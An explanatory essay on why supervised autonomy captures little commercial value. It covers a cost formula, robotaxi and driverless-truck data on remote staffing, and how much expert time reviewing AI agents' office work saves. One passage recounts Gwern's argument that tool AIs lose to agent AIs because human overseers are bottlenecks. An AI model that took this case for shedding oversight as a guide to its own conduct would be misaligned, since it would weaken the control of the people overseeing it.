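# Why autonomy that still needs human supervision captures little of its commercial value

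## What is the argument, and what counts as supervision?

A driverless taxi carries passengers with nobody at the wheel. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task of many steps, for example by searching the web, running code or filling in a form, whereas a plain chatbot returns a single reply. Companies expect both to save wages, because the taxi firm would stop paying drivers and the office would stop paying people to do the task. Until a firm trusts the system to work unsupervised, it runs it in supervised operation, which means a person must watch the system work or check its output, and correct it when needed. According to a four-step argument, very little of the expected value is left while that person is still there.

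1. Most of the commercial value of an autonomous system lies in the human time that it removes.
2. Supervision keeps most of that human time.
3. Supervised operation therefore earns little, and can lose money once the operator has paid for the technology.
4. Firms therefore push to remove the supervisor.

The share of a service's cost that goes on human time and the share of that time still needed under supervision are both empirical, and both can differ between trades. General Motors, for example, put the cost of ride-hailing at around $3 a mile, most of it for the driver, and at around $1 without one, according to Axios' *Parsing the profit formula for robotaxis* (2019). If both shares are high, it follows by arithmetic that supervised operation earns little. The claim that firms will then push to remove the supervisor is a prediction about their behavior, not arithmetic, because they could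 instead give each supervisor more machines, sell the supervised product for less, or drop the project.

### Four kinds of supervision

Continuous watching takes the most time. A safety driver, an employee who rides in the vehicle to intervene if the system errs, does it for a whole shift. The owner of a car with a driver-assistance system does it on the motorway. Neither can do anything else while watching, even if they rarely touch the wheel. *Driving Automation Definitions*, an online guide to the industry's vocabulary, counts a person who is supposed to pay attention as still driving.

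Standby for takeover is a looser form of supervision. The person may look away but must take control when the system alerts them. Brad Templeton's *Of the SAE's robocar "levels" only level 4 will be meaningful* (2016) estimates that they would get perhaps 10 to 60 seconds of warning. Someone on standby can read a book but cannot leave the car, so a taxi company would still have to pay them for the whole shift.

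A machine can also stop, or continue cautiously, and request advice from a person. In remote assistance, off-site staff provide this advice but do not drive the vehicle. One employee can serve many vehicles because most of them need no advice at any given moment. In remote driving, the off-site person steers the vehicle. Assembly reported that the 2021 revision of the industry's main standard gave the two functions separate definitions.

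One kind of supervision is checking finished work, which begins only when the machine has stopped. It mainly takes review time, the time a person spends judging whether the output is good enough to use. Writing instructions and fixing faults take additional time. A reviewer can save time by skimming, but this leads to more escaped errors, which are mistakes that pass the check and reach the customer or the world. This kind of supervision is possible for a report or a piece of code but not for a taxi ride, because nobody can inspect the trip before the passenger takes it.

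The car industry classifies driving automation by what the person must do. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard known as J3016, has six levels, from 0 to 5, and three of them matter here.

- At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver "must constantly supervise", in the words of a chart from SAE International (2021), and must be ready to take over with or without warning, as the Alliance for Automotive Innovation adds.
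- At Level 3 the car does all the driving under limited conditions, and a person must drive when it asks, after what CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) describes as some time to get ready.
- At Level 4 the car does all the driving under limited conditions and never falls back on a driver.

Level 4 permits driverless operation, in which a vehicle carries passengers or freight while no one aboard or watching continuously is responsible for the driving. Remote assistance is still allowed. For accounting purposes, a company does not reach Level 4 just by building a car capable of it. In *Steps to autonomous cars* (2018), the technology analyst Benedict Evans classed the prototypes of the time as effectively Level 2, or Level 3 at best, because they still needed safety drivers. He also pointed out that the level depends on the place, so the same car might manage Level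 4 in one neighbourhood and only Level 2 in another.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) provides the closest equivalent for AI agents, with five levels named after the user's role. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the work, sees everything the agent does and can take over at any moment, which is the closest of the five to continuous watching. A consultant gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it gets stuck, needs a password or needs sign-off on a consequential action, much as remote assistants hear from a self-driving car. An observer has only activity logs and an emergency off-switch.

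Standby supervision translates badly from cars to agents, because an agent can usually wait for help. A car at speed that needs a driver needs one within seconds, whereas an agent stuck on a login page can usually wait until its user is free. The ladder's five roles describe what the user does while the agent is running, so none of them covers checking finished work. An agent that runs for six hours without interruption may still hand over a report that someone has to read line by line.

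Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability, because the developer of a strong agent can still make it ask before every action. A firm can therefore choose, within limits, how much supervision to pay for, but it must accept the errors that result. They also warn that approvers may drift into rubber-stamping, which takes little time and catches few errors. To find out how much help an agent needs, they propose running it on test tasks, first alone, then with approvals only, then with consultation, and so on until it passes a set standard of accuracy. This would identify the role a person must play, which is close to the quantity the commercial argument depends on, although it would not measure supervision in minutes.

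### The saving formula

Suppose that one unit of output (a taxi trip, a reviewed contract, a software fix) takes *t* hours of work at a wage of *w* an hour, and that everything else costs *k*. By hand the unit costs *wt* + *k*. Automation adds a technology cost *a* for each unit, which covers sensors, computing, software and mapping. It leaves some human work behind, and the remaining human share, *h*, is the human time still needed per unit divided by the human time needed without automation. The automated unit then costs *hwt* + *k* + *a*. Subtract one cost from the other, and the saving is

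(1 − *h*)*wt* − *a*.

Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that a taxi driver earns $20 an hour and a trip takes half an hour, so *wt* is $10. Other costs are $5, and the technology costs $3. With an ordinary driver and no technology, the trip costs $15.

| Remaining human share (*h*) | Labour (*hwt*) | Other costs (*k*) | Technology (*a*) | Total | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.00 | $5.00 | $3.00 | $18.00 | −$3.00 |
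| 0.5 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $3.00 | $13.00 | $2.00 |
| 0.05 | $0.50 | $5.00 | $3.00 | $8.50 | $6.50 |

With a safety driver in every car, *h* is 1 and the operator loses exactly *a* on each trip, because it pays for both the driver and the technology meant to replace the driver. The maximum saving, with no human time, is $7 per trip. Halving the human time saves only $2, less than a third of the maximum, because the technology costs the same however much labour it displaces. At *h* = 0.05, the operator gets 93% of the maximum saving.

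The operator breaks even where *h* equals 1 − *a*/*wt*, which is 0.7 in this example. If the technology cost $6 a trip, the break-even point would fall to 0.4 and halving the labour would lose a dollar. If it cost almost nothing, halving the labour would capture about half of the possible saving, and the claim that it captures "little" would not hold. So the argument is strongest where the equipment is expensive relative to the wages it replaces. A cheap program that drafts a highly paid professional's letters can pay for itself while its user still does most of the old work.

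*h* counts the time a person is on duty, not just the time they spend intervening. Fortune (2017) described a trip of about 180 miles in which a truck from the startup Starsky Robotics drove itself for about 85% of the time. The company planned to begin regular service with a safety driver still behind the wheel, which would make *h* 1 rather than 0.15, because the driver would be on duty for the whole journey. Evans noted that highways make up 80–90% of a long-haul truck's mileage, so a truck that drives itself only on highways could be worth having, with a human driver for each end of the trip, like the pilot who takes a ship into harbour. This saves labour only if the driver leaves the truck for the highway section.

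The supervision ratio is the number of vehicles or agents that one person on duty oversees. If a supervisor works the same hours as the drivers did, a ratio of *n* makes *h* equal to 1/*n*. Two cars per supervisor correspond to the middle row of the table, and twenty correspond to the bottom row. Starsky's founder, Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, told Fortune that each of his remote drivers would monitor, and occasionally control, between 10 and 30 trucks, which would put *h* between 0.1 and about 0.03.

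The formula assumes that supervisors earn what drivers earn and that the machine produces the same quantity and quality of work as a driver, though a real firm might change any of these. A robotaxi that also runs all night lowers *a* by spreading its equipment cost over more trips, while uncaught errors raise *a*.

### Who supplies the supervision

The formula applies as it stands when the firm pays the supervisor, because the wage is the firm's own cost. When the customer supervises, the seller doesn't pay for that time. A carmaker that sells a Level 2 system spends *a* but pays no supervisors' wages, so it can make a profit at *h* = 1, while a taxi company with safety drivers cannot.

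Someone who buys a car with supervised autonomy still sits at the wheel and watches the road, so they save no time and the carmaker is selling only comfort. Templeton thought supervised autopilot "little more than a more advanced cruise control", and perhaps not even as relaxing. Evans put the buyer's side as two yes-or-no questions: can I read instead of watching the road, and can I go to sleep in the back? For the buyer, *w* in the formula is the value they place on an hour of their own attention, and the saving is roughly the most the carmaker can charge.

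Often, a software company sells an AI agent, an employer buys it, and the employer's staff check its output. The seller doesn't pay for the checking, but the employer does, at professional rates, so for the employer this is paid supervision. A private person who uses an agent to book a holiday and then checks the dates is a customer-supervisor.

### Earlier statements of the argument

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces graded scales of automation to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea machines remotely. The commercial argument about the person in the loop developed later, in a debate about safety. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described what he called "tool AI", software that works out the best course of action and shows it to a person, who decides whether to take it. His example, as LessWrong's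 *Tool AI* recounts, was Google Maps, which plots a route and leaves the driving to the user. Karnofsky thought very capable systems of this kind could be extremely useful and much safer than systems that act on their own.

The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replied that such tools would lose in the market. One argument is about intelligence, since systems that act also learn better. The economic argument is that people are bottlenecks. It relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a process that isn't sped up limits the gain from speeding up the rest. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision of a trading program, even infinitely fast software can only double its pace. In general, if a person takes up a share *h* of the original time, the speed-up can't exceed 1/*h*. Gwern also returned to Karnofsky's own example of Google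 Maps, arguing that what people want from it is "to be at our destination without doing any driving".

Gwern expected the gain from replacing the human to grow as the AI improves. That holds for speed, since every cut in machine time makes the person a larger part of the remaining delay. It does not hold for wages, because the labour still to be saved is *hwt*, which in the taxi example falls from $10 a trip with a safety driver in every car to 50 cents with one supervisor for twenty cars. A taxi company therefore has much less reason than a trading firm to remove the last human, unless the human also makes the results worse. Gwern thought that humans do make results worse, and cited "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help and, from about 2007, increasingly won by exploiting the mistakes of the human on the other side. He granted that law, fear of rare disasters and the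 risk of many systems failing at once may slow or even stop the change, but thought the pressure for it would always remain. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a more recent page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also makes the commercial claim, saying that AI companies build agents because it makes business sense and their users want them.

Two writers applied much the same reasoning to cars in October 2016. Templeton argued that only Level 4 matters, because a vehicle that can drive with nobody inside makes most of the interesting uses possible. He also had a safety reason for leaving out the human, since Google had tried the standby arrangement in 2013, judged it unsafe and taken the steering wheel out of its experimental cars. The transit planner Jarrett Walker, in Human Transit's *Are Fully Driverless Vehicles Coming Soon?* (2016), wrote that the economics of hired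 transport change only when the driver is gone. He thought this would happen at Level 5, when a car can drive anywhere, though a Level 4 taxi that stays inside one city needs no driver either. Walker was less sure where the difficulty of keeping a bored person alert would lead. He thought it might push some firms into full automation too early and persuade many drivers to stop at Level 2.

Coverage of the trucking company Starsky contains both a plain statement of the argument and evidence against it. Heavy Duty Trucking quoted the view that an autonomous truck that still needs a physical driver "doesn't solve the problem". Yet Isegoria's *True autonomy is worth almost nothing* (2022) quotes Seltz-Axmacher on the company's financial model, which projected margins of 42% with one remote person paying full attention to each truck, and 58% if that person had to attend only to the first and last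 miles. Removing the person altogether would have added less than 2%.

According to the formula, a full-time watcher for every truck should mean a loss. The most likely explanation is that moving the person out of the cab changes things the formula holds fixed. Seltz-Axmacher describes an industry built around a chronic shortage of long-haul drivers, and a desk job near home is presumably easier to fill than one that requires weeks on the road. These are a founder's projections, not results from trucks in service. But if they are roughly right, a good part of the value in long-haul freight comes from emptying the cab, more comes from cutting the hours of attention, and almost none comes from eliminating the last few minutes of human help.

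## How much does removing the driver save in taxis and trucks?

In a rich city, the driver accounts for most of the cost of a taxi ride. Bösch, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Cost-based analysis of autonomous mobility services*, calculated the running costs of different kinds of transport by adding up items such as purchase, insurance, fuel, parking and wages, then adjusted each item for a self-driving fleet. Becker, Becker and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of vehicle automation and electric propulsion on production costs*, applied the method to 17 cities. They found that the driver's pay made up 87% of a taxi's operating cost in Zurich, the highest share, and 43% in Jakarta, the lowest.

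The table below uses their results for six of the cities and sets the cost of an ordinary taxi in each at 100. The last column is the cost of the driverless electric taxi minus an ordinary taxi's costs other than the driver.

| City | Driver's pay | Everything else | Driverless electric taxi | Net cost added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich | 87 | 13 | 15 | 2 |
| San Francisco | 80 | 20 | 23 | 3 |
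| Austin | 78 | 22 | 27 | 5 |
| Beijing | 71 | 29 | 32 | 3 |
| Delhi | 46 | 54 | 66 | 12 |
| Jakarta | 43 | 57 | 59 | 2 |

A driverless taxi would cost 85% less than an ordinary one in Zurich but only 34% less in Delhi, mostly because of the difference in wages. Becker and colleagues thought that in low-wage cities the saving might not outweigh a human driver's service, safety and ability to deal with the unexpected.

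The last column corresponds to the technology cost *a* in the saving formula. It is surprisingly small, partly because the new vehicles save money on fuel, maintenance and insurance, which offsets the price of the equipment. The assumptions probably explain the rest. Becker and colleagues thought sensors were prohibitively expensive at the time, so they used the prices they expected in a future mass market. They also assumed an efficient service with a large fleet. Their numbers are a good guide to what a driver costs, but not to how much a company with a few hundred cars would save by removing the driver.

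### What a company pays for instead of a driver

Taxi drivers also clean the car while they wait for a fare, and passengers probably make less mess when someone is watching. For both reasons, Becker and colleagues expected cleaning to make up a substantial share of a driverless taxi's costs, since the car must regularly drive to a service point to be cleaned. In the 2017 working-paper version, Bösch and colleagues warned that cleaning could eliminate shared fleets' expected advantage over private cars.

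McKinsey's *The road to affordable autonomous mobility*, an older forecast for 2030, lists more costs. Technicians must check the vehicles often, trace faults, and service and recalibrate the sensors. The maps need constant updating, the computers use extra energy, and someone has to staff a remote control centre. The largest item in McKinsey's estimate is the business around the ride, which includes the app, payments, customer support, marketing and administration. A fleet also needs depots with chargers and parking, and a crew to drive out to any car that gets stuck. Cleaners, technicians and roadside crews do not supervise the driving, so their pay is a cost in *a*, not in the remaining human share *h*.

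At present these costs exceed the driver's wage. In *Here at Last*, from Boston Consulting Group, Hagenmaier, Pfaffinger and colleagues (2026) estimate that robotaxis cost an average of more than $8 a kilometre to operate in some markets. General Motors' older figure for ride-hailing with a driver was around $3 a mile, or less than $2 a kilometre. Hagenmaier and colleagues found that most operators keep fares below their costs to attract customers, and expect US costs to fall to about 80 cents a kilometre by 2035.

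Scale explains much of the gap between $8 and 80 cents. Hagenmaier and colleagues estimate that starting commercial service in a new US city costs $15 million to $30 million, and that an operator then adds only 250 to 300 cars a year. The launch cost alone comes to $50,000 to $120,000 for each car added in the first year. They think an operator needs 15,000 to 20,000 vehicles, probably across 10 to 15 cities, to cover its operating costs, and could reach that point in about seven years.

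Forecasts for mature fleets disagree widely. McKinsey thought a robotaxi trip could cost 40–50% as much as a ride-hailing trip with a driver. *Producing the Autonomous Vehicle Kilometer*, by the consultancy P3, puts the cost at about €2.50 per vehicle-kilometre in a stable early service and about €1.40 at scale, compared with €1.40 to €1.50 for an ordinary taxi. On P3's estimates, removing every driver and building a large fleet would leave the cost per kilometre roughly unchanged, although P3 expects further reductions within five years.

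The P3 figures can also be used to estimate roughly what a safety driver costs. Becker and colleagues attribute 85% of a taxi's cost in Berlin to the driver, which would be about €1.23 for a taxi that costs €1.45 per kilometre. Adding a safety driver at that cost would raise the cost of an early robotaxi from €2.50 to about €3.70 per kilometre, two and a half times that of the taxi. Even in a mature fleet, the ride would cost about €2.60 per kilometre. These estimates might be slightly high, because P3's totals already include some remote supervision that a car with a safety driver may not need.

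In the Zurich model, by contrast, a safety driver would raise the cost of a ride only from 100 to 102, because the equipment is assumed to cost almost nothing. Both estimates imply that supervised taxis lose money. They differ on how much a company gains by removing the driver, which depends much more on the cost of whatever replaces the driver than on the driver's wage.

### How many vehicles one person can oversee

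A company can have one remote supervisor oversee several cars. The next table shows the wage cost that remains as each supervisor takes on more vehicles. It uses the earlier example of a half-hour trip with a driver paid $20 an hour, and assumes that remote staff earn the same wage.

| Vehicles per person | Wage left per trip | Driver's wage saved | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.00 | 0% | – |
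| 3 | $3.33 | 67% | $6.67 |
| 10 | $1.00 | 90% | $2.33 |
| 43 | $0.23 | 98% | $0.77 |
| No supervisor | $0.00 | 100% | $0.23 |

Two-thirds of the possible saving comes from moving from one vehicle per person to three. Raising the number of vehicles per person from *n* to *n* + 1 saves *wt*/(*n*(*n* + 1)) a trip, so the gains shrink quickly. The second vehicle saves $5 a trip and the third saves $1.67, but the forty-third saves about half a cent. A company that has reached 43 would save only another 23 cents a trip by eliminating its remote staff. Companies therefore have a strong commercial incentive to take the person out of the car but only a weak one to empty the remote centre.

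Nobody can watch three roads at once and brake in time on any of them, so a company can't go from one car per safety driver to three by asking its drivers to work harder. The car has to handle every urgent situation by itself, or at least stop safely, and request help only when it can wait for an answer. That is the hard technical step, and once it's done, the number of cars per person depends mainly on how often each car requests help and how long each answer takes.

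Small fleets also struggle to reach high ratios of vehicles to remote staff. Requests arrive at random, so a company needs spare staff for the busy minutes, and a service that runs all night needs someone on duty even if only five cars are out. According to *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), a reply to a US senator, remote staff at the driverless trucking company Aurora work 12-hour shifts, alternating between three and four days a week, which averages 42 hours. Filling one seat around the clock therefore takes four employees. Aurora would need eight people to keep one seat filled at each of its two centres, whether it ran 20 trucks or 200.

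Breaks add a little more. In its reply to the same senator, May Mobility said its remote staff get ten minutes off for every 75 minutes worked, plus lunch. They actively work for 6 hours and 55 minutes of a shift lasting 7 hours and 45 minutes, so if May Mobility pays for the full shift, it pays for about 12% more time than they work.

### Waymo's remote assistance

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, according to its paper *Advice, not control* (2026). Its fleet had 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 for each agent on duty, and drove more than four million miles and provided more than 400,000 rides a week. The agents answer requests and don't continuously monitor the cars, and the software decides whether to follow their advice.

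Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, or about 42 million seconds. Dividing by the mileage and the number of rides gives at most about 11 seconds of agent time per mile and 1.8 minutes per ride. Agents spend less time than this helping, because the hours include waiting for requests and the mileage and ride totals are minimums.

The ratio of 43 vehicles per agent is too high, though, because not all the vehicles are on the road at once. If the average ride lasts half an hour, 400,000 rides take 200,000 of the 504,000 hours that 3,000 cars have in a week. On average, about 1,200 cars would be carrying passengers, or 17 for each agent. Each 30-minute ride then needs about 1.8 minutes of an agent's time, so the remaining human share is about 0.06. At $20 an hour, the agents cost 59 cents a ride, against $10 for a driver. The real share may be lower, since an ordinary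 taxi driver is also on duty between fares.

Even with the less favorable ratio, Waymo has removed about 94% of the driver's time, but this estimate leaves out other costs. Waymo's count of 70 includes its Event Response Team, which deals with emergency services and the aftermath of collisions, but Waymo doesn't mention the people who clean and charge the cars, answer passengers' calls or collect a car that can't move. It also doesn't disclose its agents' pay. The average also doesn't show peaks in demand. If a power cut turned off a city's traffic lights, hundreds of cars might need help in the same few minutes, and a company with only enough staff for average demand would have cars blocking the streets.

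### What the companies refused to tell Senator Markey

Data on how often the cars need remote help is missing. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox 14 questions about their remote staff. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Markey's office, says all seven refused to disclose how often those staff intervene.

Some companies explained their refusal. Interiano wrote only that the frequency at Aurora "varies". May Mobility said that its rate is confidential and changes continually as the technology improves, that companies don't measure it in a standard way, and that the figure could mislead. Nuro said that details of its operations could create security vulnerabilities or disclose proprietary information. Markey had also asked for each company's policy on the number of vehicles per operator, but Aurora, May Mobility,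 Motional and Nuro didn't give a number.

Motional's reply comes closest to a measurement. In 2022, about 90% of its remote sessions dealt with unusual stationary obstacles. By 2026 the share had fallen to about 6%, which the company credits to better lane changes and other avoidance skills. But Motional didn't disclose the total number of sessions, so the share may have fallen because sessions about obstacles became less common or because other sessions became more common. Motional also said that when its remote staff can't solve a problem, it may send field staff who are stationed nearby. The company has to pay these staff whether or not a car gets stuck.

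Waymo's staffing limits how often its cars can get help from agents. If each request took an agent one minute and the agents never rested, they could handle about one request for every six miles driven. The true rate must be lower, or the sessions shorter. This limit is too loose to show whether a car needs help on most trips or only once a week.

Markey was mainly concerned with safety, but some of his findings affect the wage bill. About half of Waymo's remote workforce is overseas, and the company told a Senate hearing that it has staff in the Philippines. No other company in the investigation uses overseas staff. One-way latency is about 250 milliseconds for Waymo's overseas staff, compared with 150 for its US staff. Markey's office considers the use of overseas staff risky and objects that they hold local driving licences, not American ones. If Congress required American staff, Waymo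 would probably have to pay more. At the ratios above it could afford to, because doubling every agent's pay would add only about 59 cents to a ride in the $20-an-hour example.

Bad advice from remote agents may be the more serious problem. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal accident investigator, found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. Waymo had told Markey that its software can reject such suggestions, but it did not reject this one. These mistakes might become more common if a company saves money by assigning more cars to each agent, leaving less time for each answer.

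Tesla's reply differed from the others in saying that its remote staff may take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. This remote driving requires one employee per car. It costs little if it happens for a minute a week but a good deal if it happens on every trip, and Tesla did not say how often it happens.

### Tesla takes the monitor out of the car

Tesla has publicly used several kinds of supervision. It began its robotaxi service with 10 to 12 supervised cars, according to Kothari in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. Each car carried an employee, so *h* was 1.

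In January 2026 Elon Musk announced that Tesla was running robotaxis in Austin with no safety monitor in the car. Hurd (2026), in *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’ Are Accompanied by Cars*, described a rider's video in which the monitors were following in a separate vehicle. With employees following and watching them, the robotaxis were not in driverless operation. The arrangement also cost more than the one it replaced, since Tesla still paid at least one monitor per robotaxi and had to run a second car. It may have been useful as a test or as publicity, but it saved no labour. Hurd expected the monitors to stay for as long as the software had limits.

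They seem to have left Austin within months. In August, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the fleet there appeared to be operating fully autonomously. The unsupervised mileage Tesla claimed rose from just over 380,000 on 22 July (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*) to 1 million by early September (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*).

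By 18 October the total had passed 3.1 million miles, with 739 vehicles active in Texas, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026). Austin accounted for about 2.1 million of those miles and Dallas for about 608,000, with the rest in Houston and three cities in Florida. A fleet that needs a monitor in every car can grow only as fast as the company hires monitors, so one would expect growth like this after Tesla removed them. Tesla was also adding vehicles, including the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, which began carrying passengers in Austin on 3 September.

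The 3.1 million miles exclude those driven with safety monitors aboard, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026). Some cars still had monitors, including a Cybercab that drove into a pothole in Austin in August, one of the crashes in the federal data. "Unsupervised" means only that no monitor is in the car. Tesla has not published how many people assist or watch the fleet remotely, so nobody outside the company can calculate *h* for these miles as they can for Waymo's.

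The miles were also comparatively easy. UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026) reported that Tesla's service areas cover only parts of each city and mostly avoid highways. California's rules require a safety driver in every Tesla robotaxi in the San Francisco Bay Area, so the company pays for a person in each car in one of the country's most expensive labour markets, while it pays for none in Austin.

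Estimates of the size of Tesla's fleet depend on how the vehicles are counted. In October, MundoNow's *Tesla promete millones de robotaxis mientras su ganancia cae* (2026) cited Texas records of 362 Model Ys and 449 Cybercabs authorised to run driverless, 811 in total. A crowd-sourced tracker had more than 1,300 vehicles by December, according to Kothari. On 2 December Tesla claimed 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari could not establish whether the total included supervised miles, so it can't safely be compared with the October figure.

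In late October, Lambert (2026) reported in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that Tesla had driven more miles than Waymo in Austin for one week, but that Waymo still drove seven times as many nationally. Unless Waymo's fleet has grown fivefold since February, neither company is near the 15,000 vehicles that Hagenmaier and colleagues consider necessary to break even. MundoNow reported that Musk told investors in October that robotaxis would not "move the needle" that quarter and that he expected them to matter financially in the second half of 2027. Removing the monitors ended one source of losses, but most of the return still depends on a much larger fleet.

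### Trucks with and without an observer

Heavy trucks burn far more fuel than taxis and cost far more to buy, so the driver makes up a smaller share of the total cost than in a Zurich taxi. Suppose the driver accounts for 40 cents of every dollar spent on an ordinary truck, and self-driving technology adds 10 cents. A driverless truck then costs 70 cents for every dollar spent on an ordinary one, and a truck with both the technology and a person aboard costs $1.10.

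That calculation leaves out the time an expensive truck spends parked, earning nothing, while its driver sleeps. Aurora staffs its remote centres for driverless operations around the clock. If anyone has to be in the cab, the truck must still stop for them to rest or carry a second person. Removing the driver is therefore worth more than the wage saved. This fits the financial projections of Starsky's founder, in which most of the benefit came from getting the person out of the cab.

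Aurora announced commercial driverless service between Dallas and Houston in May 2025, according to Hayek's *US Grants Safety Feature Exemption For Self-Driving Trucks* (2026), but its first-generation trucks carried a safety observer. In July 2026 the company introduced a second generation that can run without one, according to *Aurora二代无人驾驶硬件移除安全员加速规模商用* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网. The truck makers PACCAR and Volvo were still deciding whether to approve operation without an observer.

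An observer who rides from Dallas to Houston keeps *h* at 1, just as a safety driver would. Aurora's driverless system had covered nearly 440,000 miles by the end of June. Aurora removed the observers when it introduced its new trucks in July, so many of those miles presumably provided useful evidence about the software but saved no labour. Morgan Stanley analysts called removing the observer a key milestone towards large-scale commercial use in 2027.

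Federal rules require the driver of a stopped truck to set out warning devices around it, which takes a few minutes but which a driverless truck cannot do. Without an exemption, an operator might have had to pay someone to ride hundreds of miles in case the truck broke down. Aurora and Waymo asked for an exemption in 2023, and Aurora sued in early 2025 after the government refused. Aurora won a three-month waiver in October 2025, which regulators extended several times, and then a five-year exemption in October 2026. Hayek reported that driverless trucks can now use flashing beacons on the cab instead of warning devices on the road.

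Aurora's fleet is still tiny, with around 20 self-driving trucks on the road when it received the exemption. Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production* reported at the end of October that the company had built more than 20 others and expected to have 200 driverless trucks in operation by the end of the year. That would require adding nearly 18 trucks a week for the rest of the year, but Aurora did not expect production to reach 20 a week until early December. Roush, which installs the equipment, was aiming for 1,000 trucks a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026). Charger Logistics has agreed to own and operate 500 of the trucks, with deliveries in 2027 and 2028.

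Drivers' organisations have fought the change. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association opposed the beacon exemption, arguing that regulators were putting technology companies' profits ahead of highway safety and truckers' livelihoods. In 2025 the Teamsters union supported a Nevada bill that would have required a trained safety operator behind the wheel of every commercial vehicle over 26,000 pounds. The bill passed the state senate but failed in the assembly, according to Hayek. Under such a law, a trucking company would have to pay for a person in every cab however good the software became, so it would have little reason to buy the technology unless fewer crashes or lower fuel use saved enough to cover its cost.

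## How much expert time is saved when a person reviews everything an AI agent produces?

When an AI agent writes a report or builds a spreadsheet, an expert can review the result afterwards instead of supervising throughout, as a safety driver does. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much time this saves on OpenAI's benchmark of the same name, which has 1,320 office tasks from 44 occupations. In one task, reproduced on the paper's conference poster, a concierge at a golf club in Hawaii must turn a list of steps and some screenshots into a printable guide to handling reservations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. Other experts then compared a person's version with a model's, without being told which was which, and chose the better one.

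The time estimate uses four averages from 220 of these tasks. Professionals reported needing an average of 404 minutes to do a task by hand, and other experts checked their reports. Graders took 109 minutes to assess a result. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, took about 4.5 minutes to produce one, and graders preferred its work to the expert's in 39% of comparisons.

Suppose an expert gives each task to GPT-5 and reviews the output. If it is at least as good as their own work would have been, they use it, and if not, they discard it and do the task by hand. The average time per task is then

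4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes.

Dividing 404 by 360 gives a speed-up of 1.12 times. If the expert used every result without reviewing it, only the model's 4.5 minutes would remain, and the speed-up would be 90 times.

Patwardhan and colleagues made the same calculation for three older OpenAI models. In the last column of their results, the expert keeps asking the model for new versions until one is good enough, instead of taking over after a failure.

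| Model | Preferred to the expert's work | No review | One try, then redo by hand | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327x | 0.87x | 0.46x |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186x | 1.02x | 1.06x |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161x | 1.08x | 1.28x |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90x | 1.12x | 1.39x |

With GPT-4o, supervised use took longer than working alone. The expert spent 109 minutes on every review, but only one result in eight was good enough to save them the work. The remaining human share, *h*, was about 1.15, meaning the expert did about 15% more work than before. In a taxi with a safety driver, *h* is at most 1, because the safety driver takes the driver's place. Reviewing office work adds a task to the original one, so it saves time only if the model succeeds often enough to make up for the review time. In this calculation the break-even success rate is 113.5/404, or 28%, which o4-mini only just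 exceeds.

Repeated attempts increase both the time saved with a strong model and the time lost with a weak one. GPT-5 needs an average of 2.6 attempts to produce an acceptable result, which takes 291 minutes including the reviews. GPT-4o needs eight attempts, and reviewing them all would take nearly 15 hours. Patwardhan and colleagues think this calculation underestimates the time models save, because experts would improve their instructions after each failure and review the next version faster. But it also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, and a model that can't do a task will probably fail at it again.

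The expert's time costs $361 to do a task by hand and $86 to review one, while running GPT-5 costs about 76 cents. The technology cost *a* is therefore close to zero, unlike a robotaxi's, so using GPT-5 cuts the cost of a task by 15%, from $361 to about $307, even though *h* is still 0.88.

### The ceiling set by review

If the model were perfect, the expert would never have to redo anything but would still spend 109 minutes reviewing each result, because they would not know it was perfect. The task would take 113.5 minutes instead of 404, a speed-up of 3.56 times. An instantaneous model would raise this only to 3.7. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a preprint by an independent researcher, points out that this is another case of Amdahl's law, with review time equal to 27% of the original task time.

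Models have moved much closer to this ceiling. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reported that GPT-5.2 beat or tied with the experts in 70.9% of comparisons. *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported rates of 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 84.9% for GPT-5.5. The next table applies the one-try formula to these rates, keeping GPT-5's 4.5 minutes of machine time and the 109 minutes of review.

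| Arrangement | Win-or-tie rate | Minutes per task | Speed-up | Share of time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, reviewed | 39.0% | 360 | 1.12x | 11% |
| GPT-5.2, reviewed | 70.9% | 231 | 1.75x | 43% |
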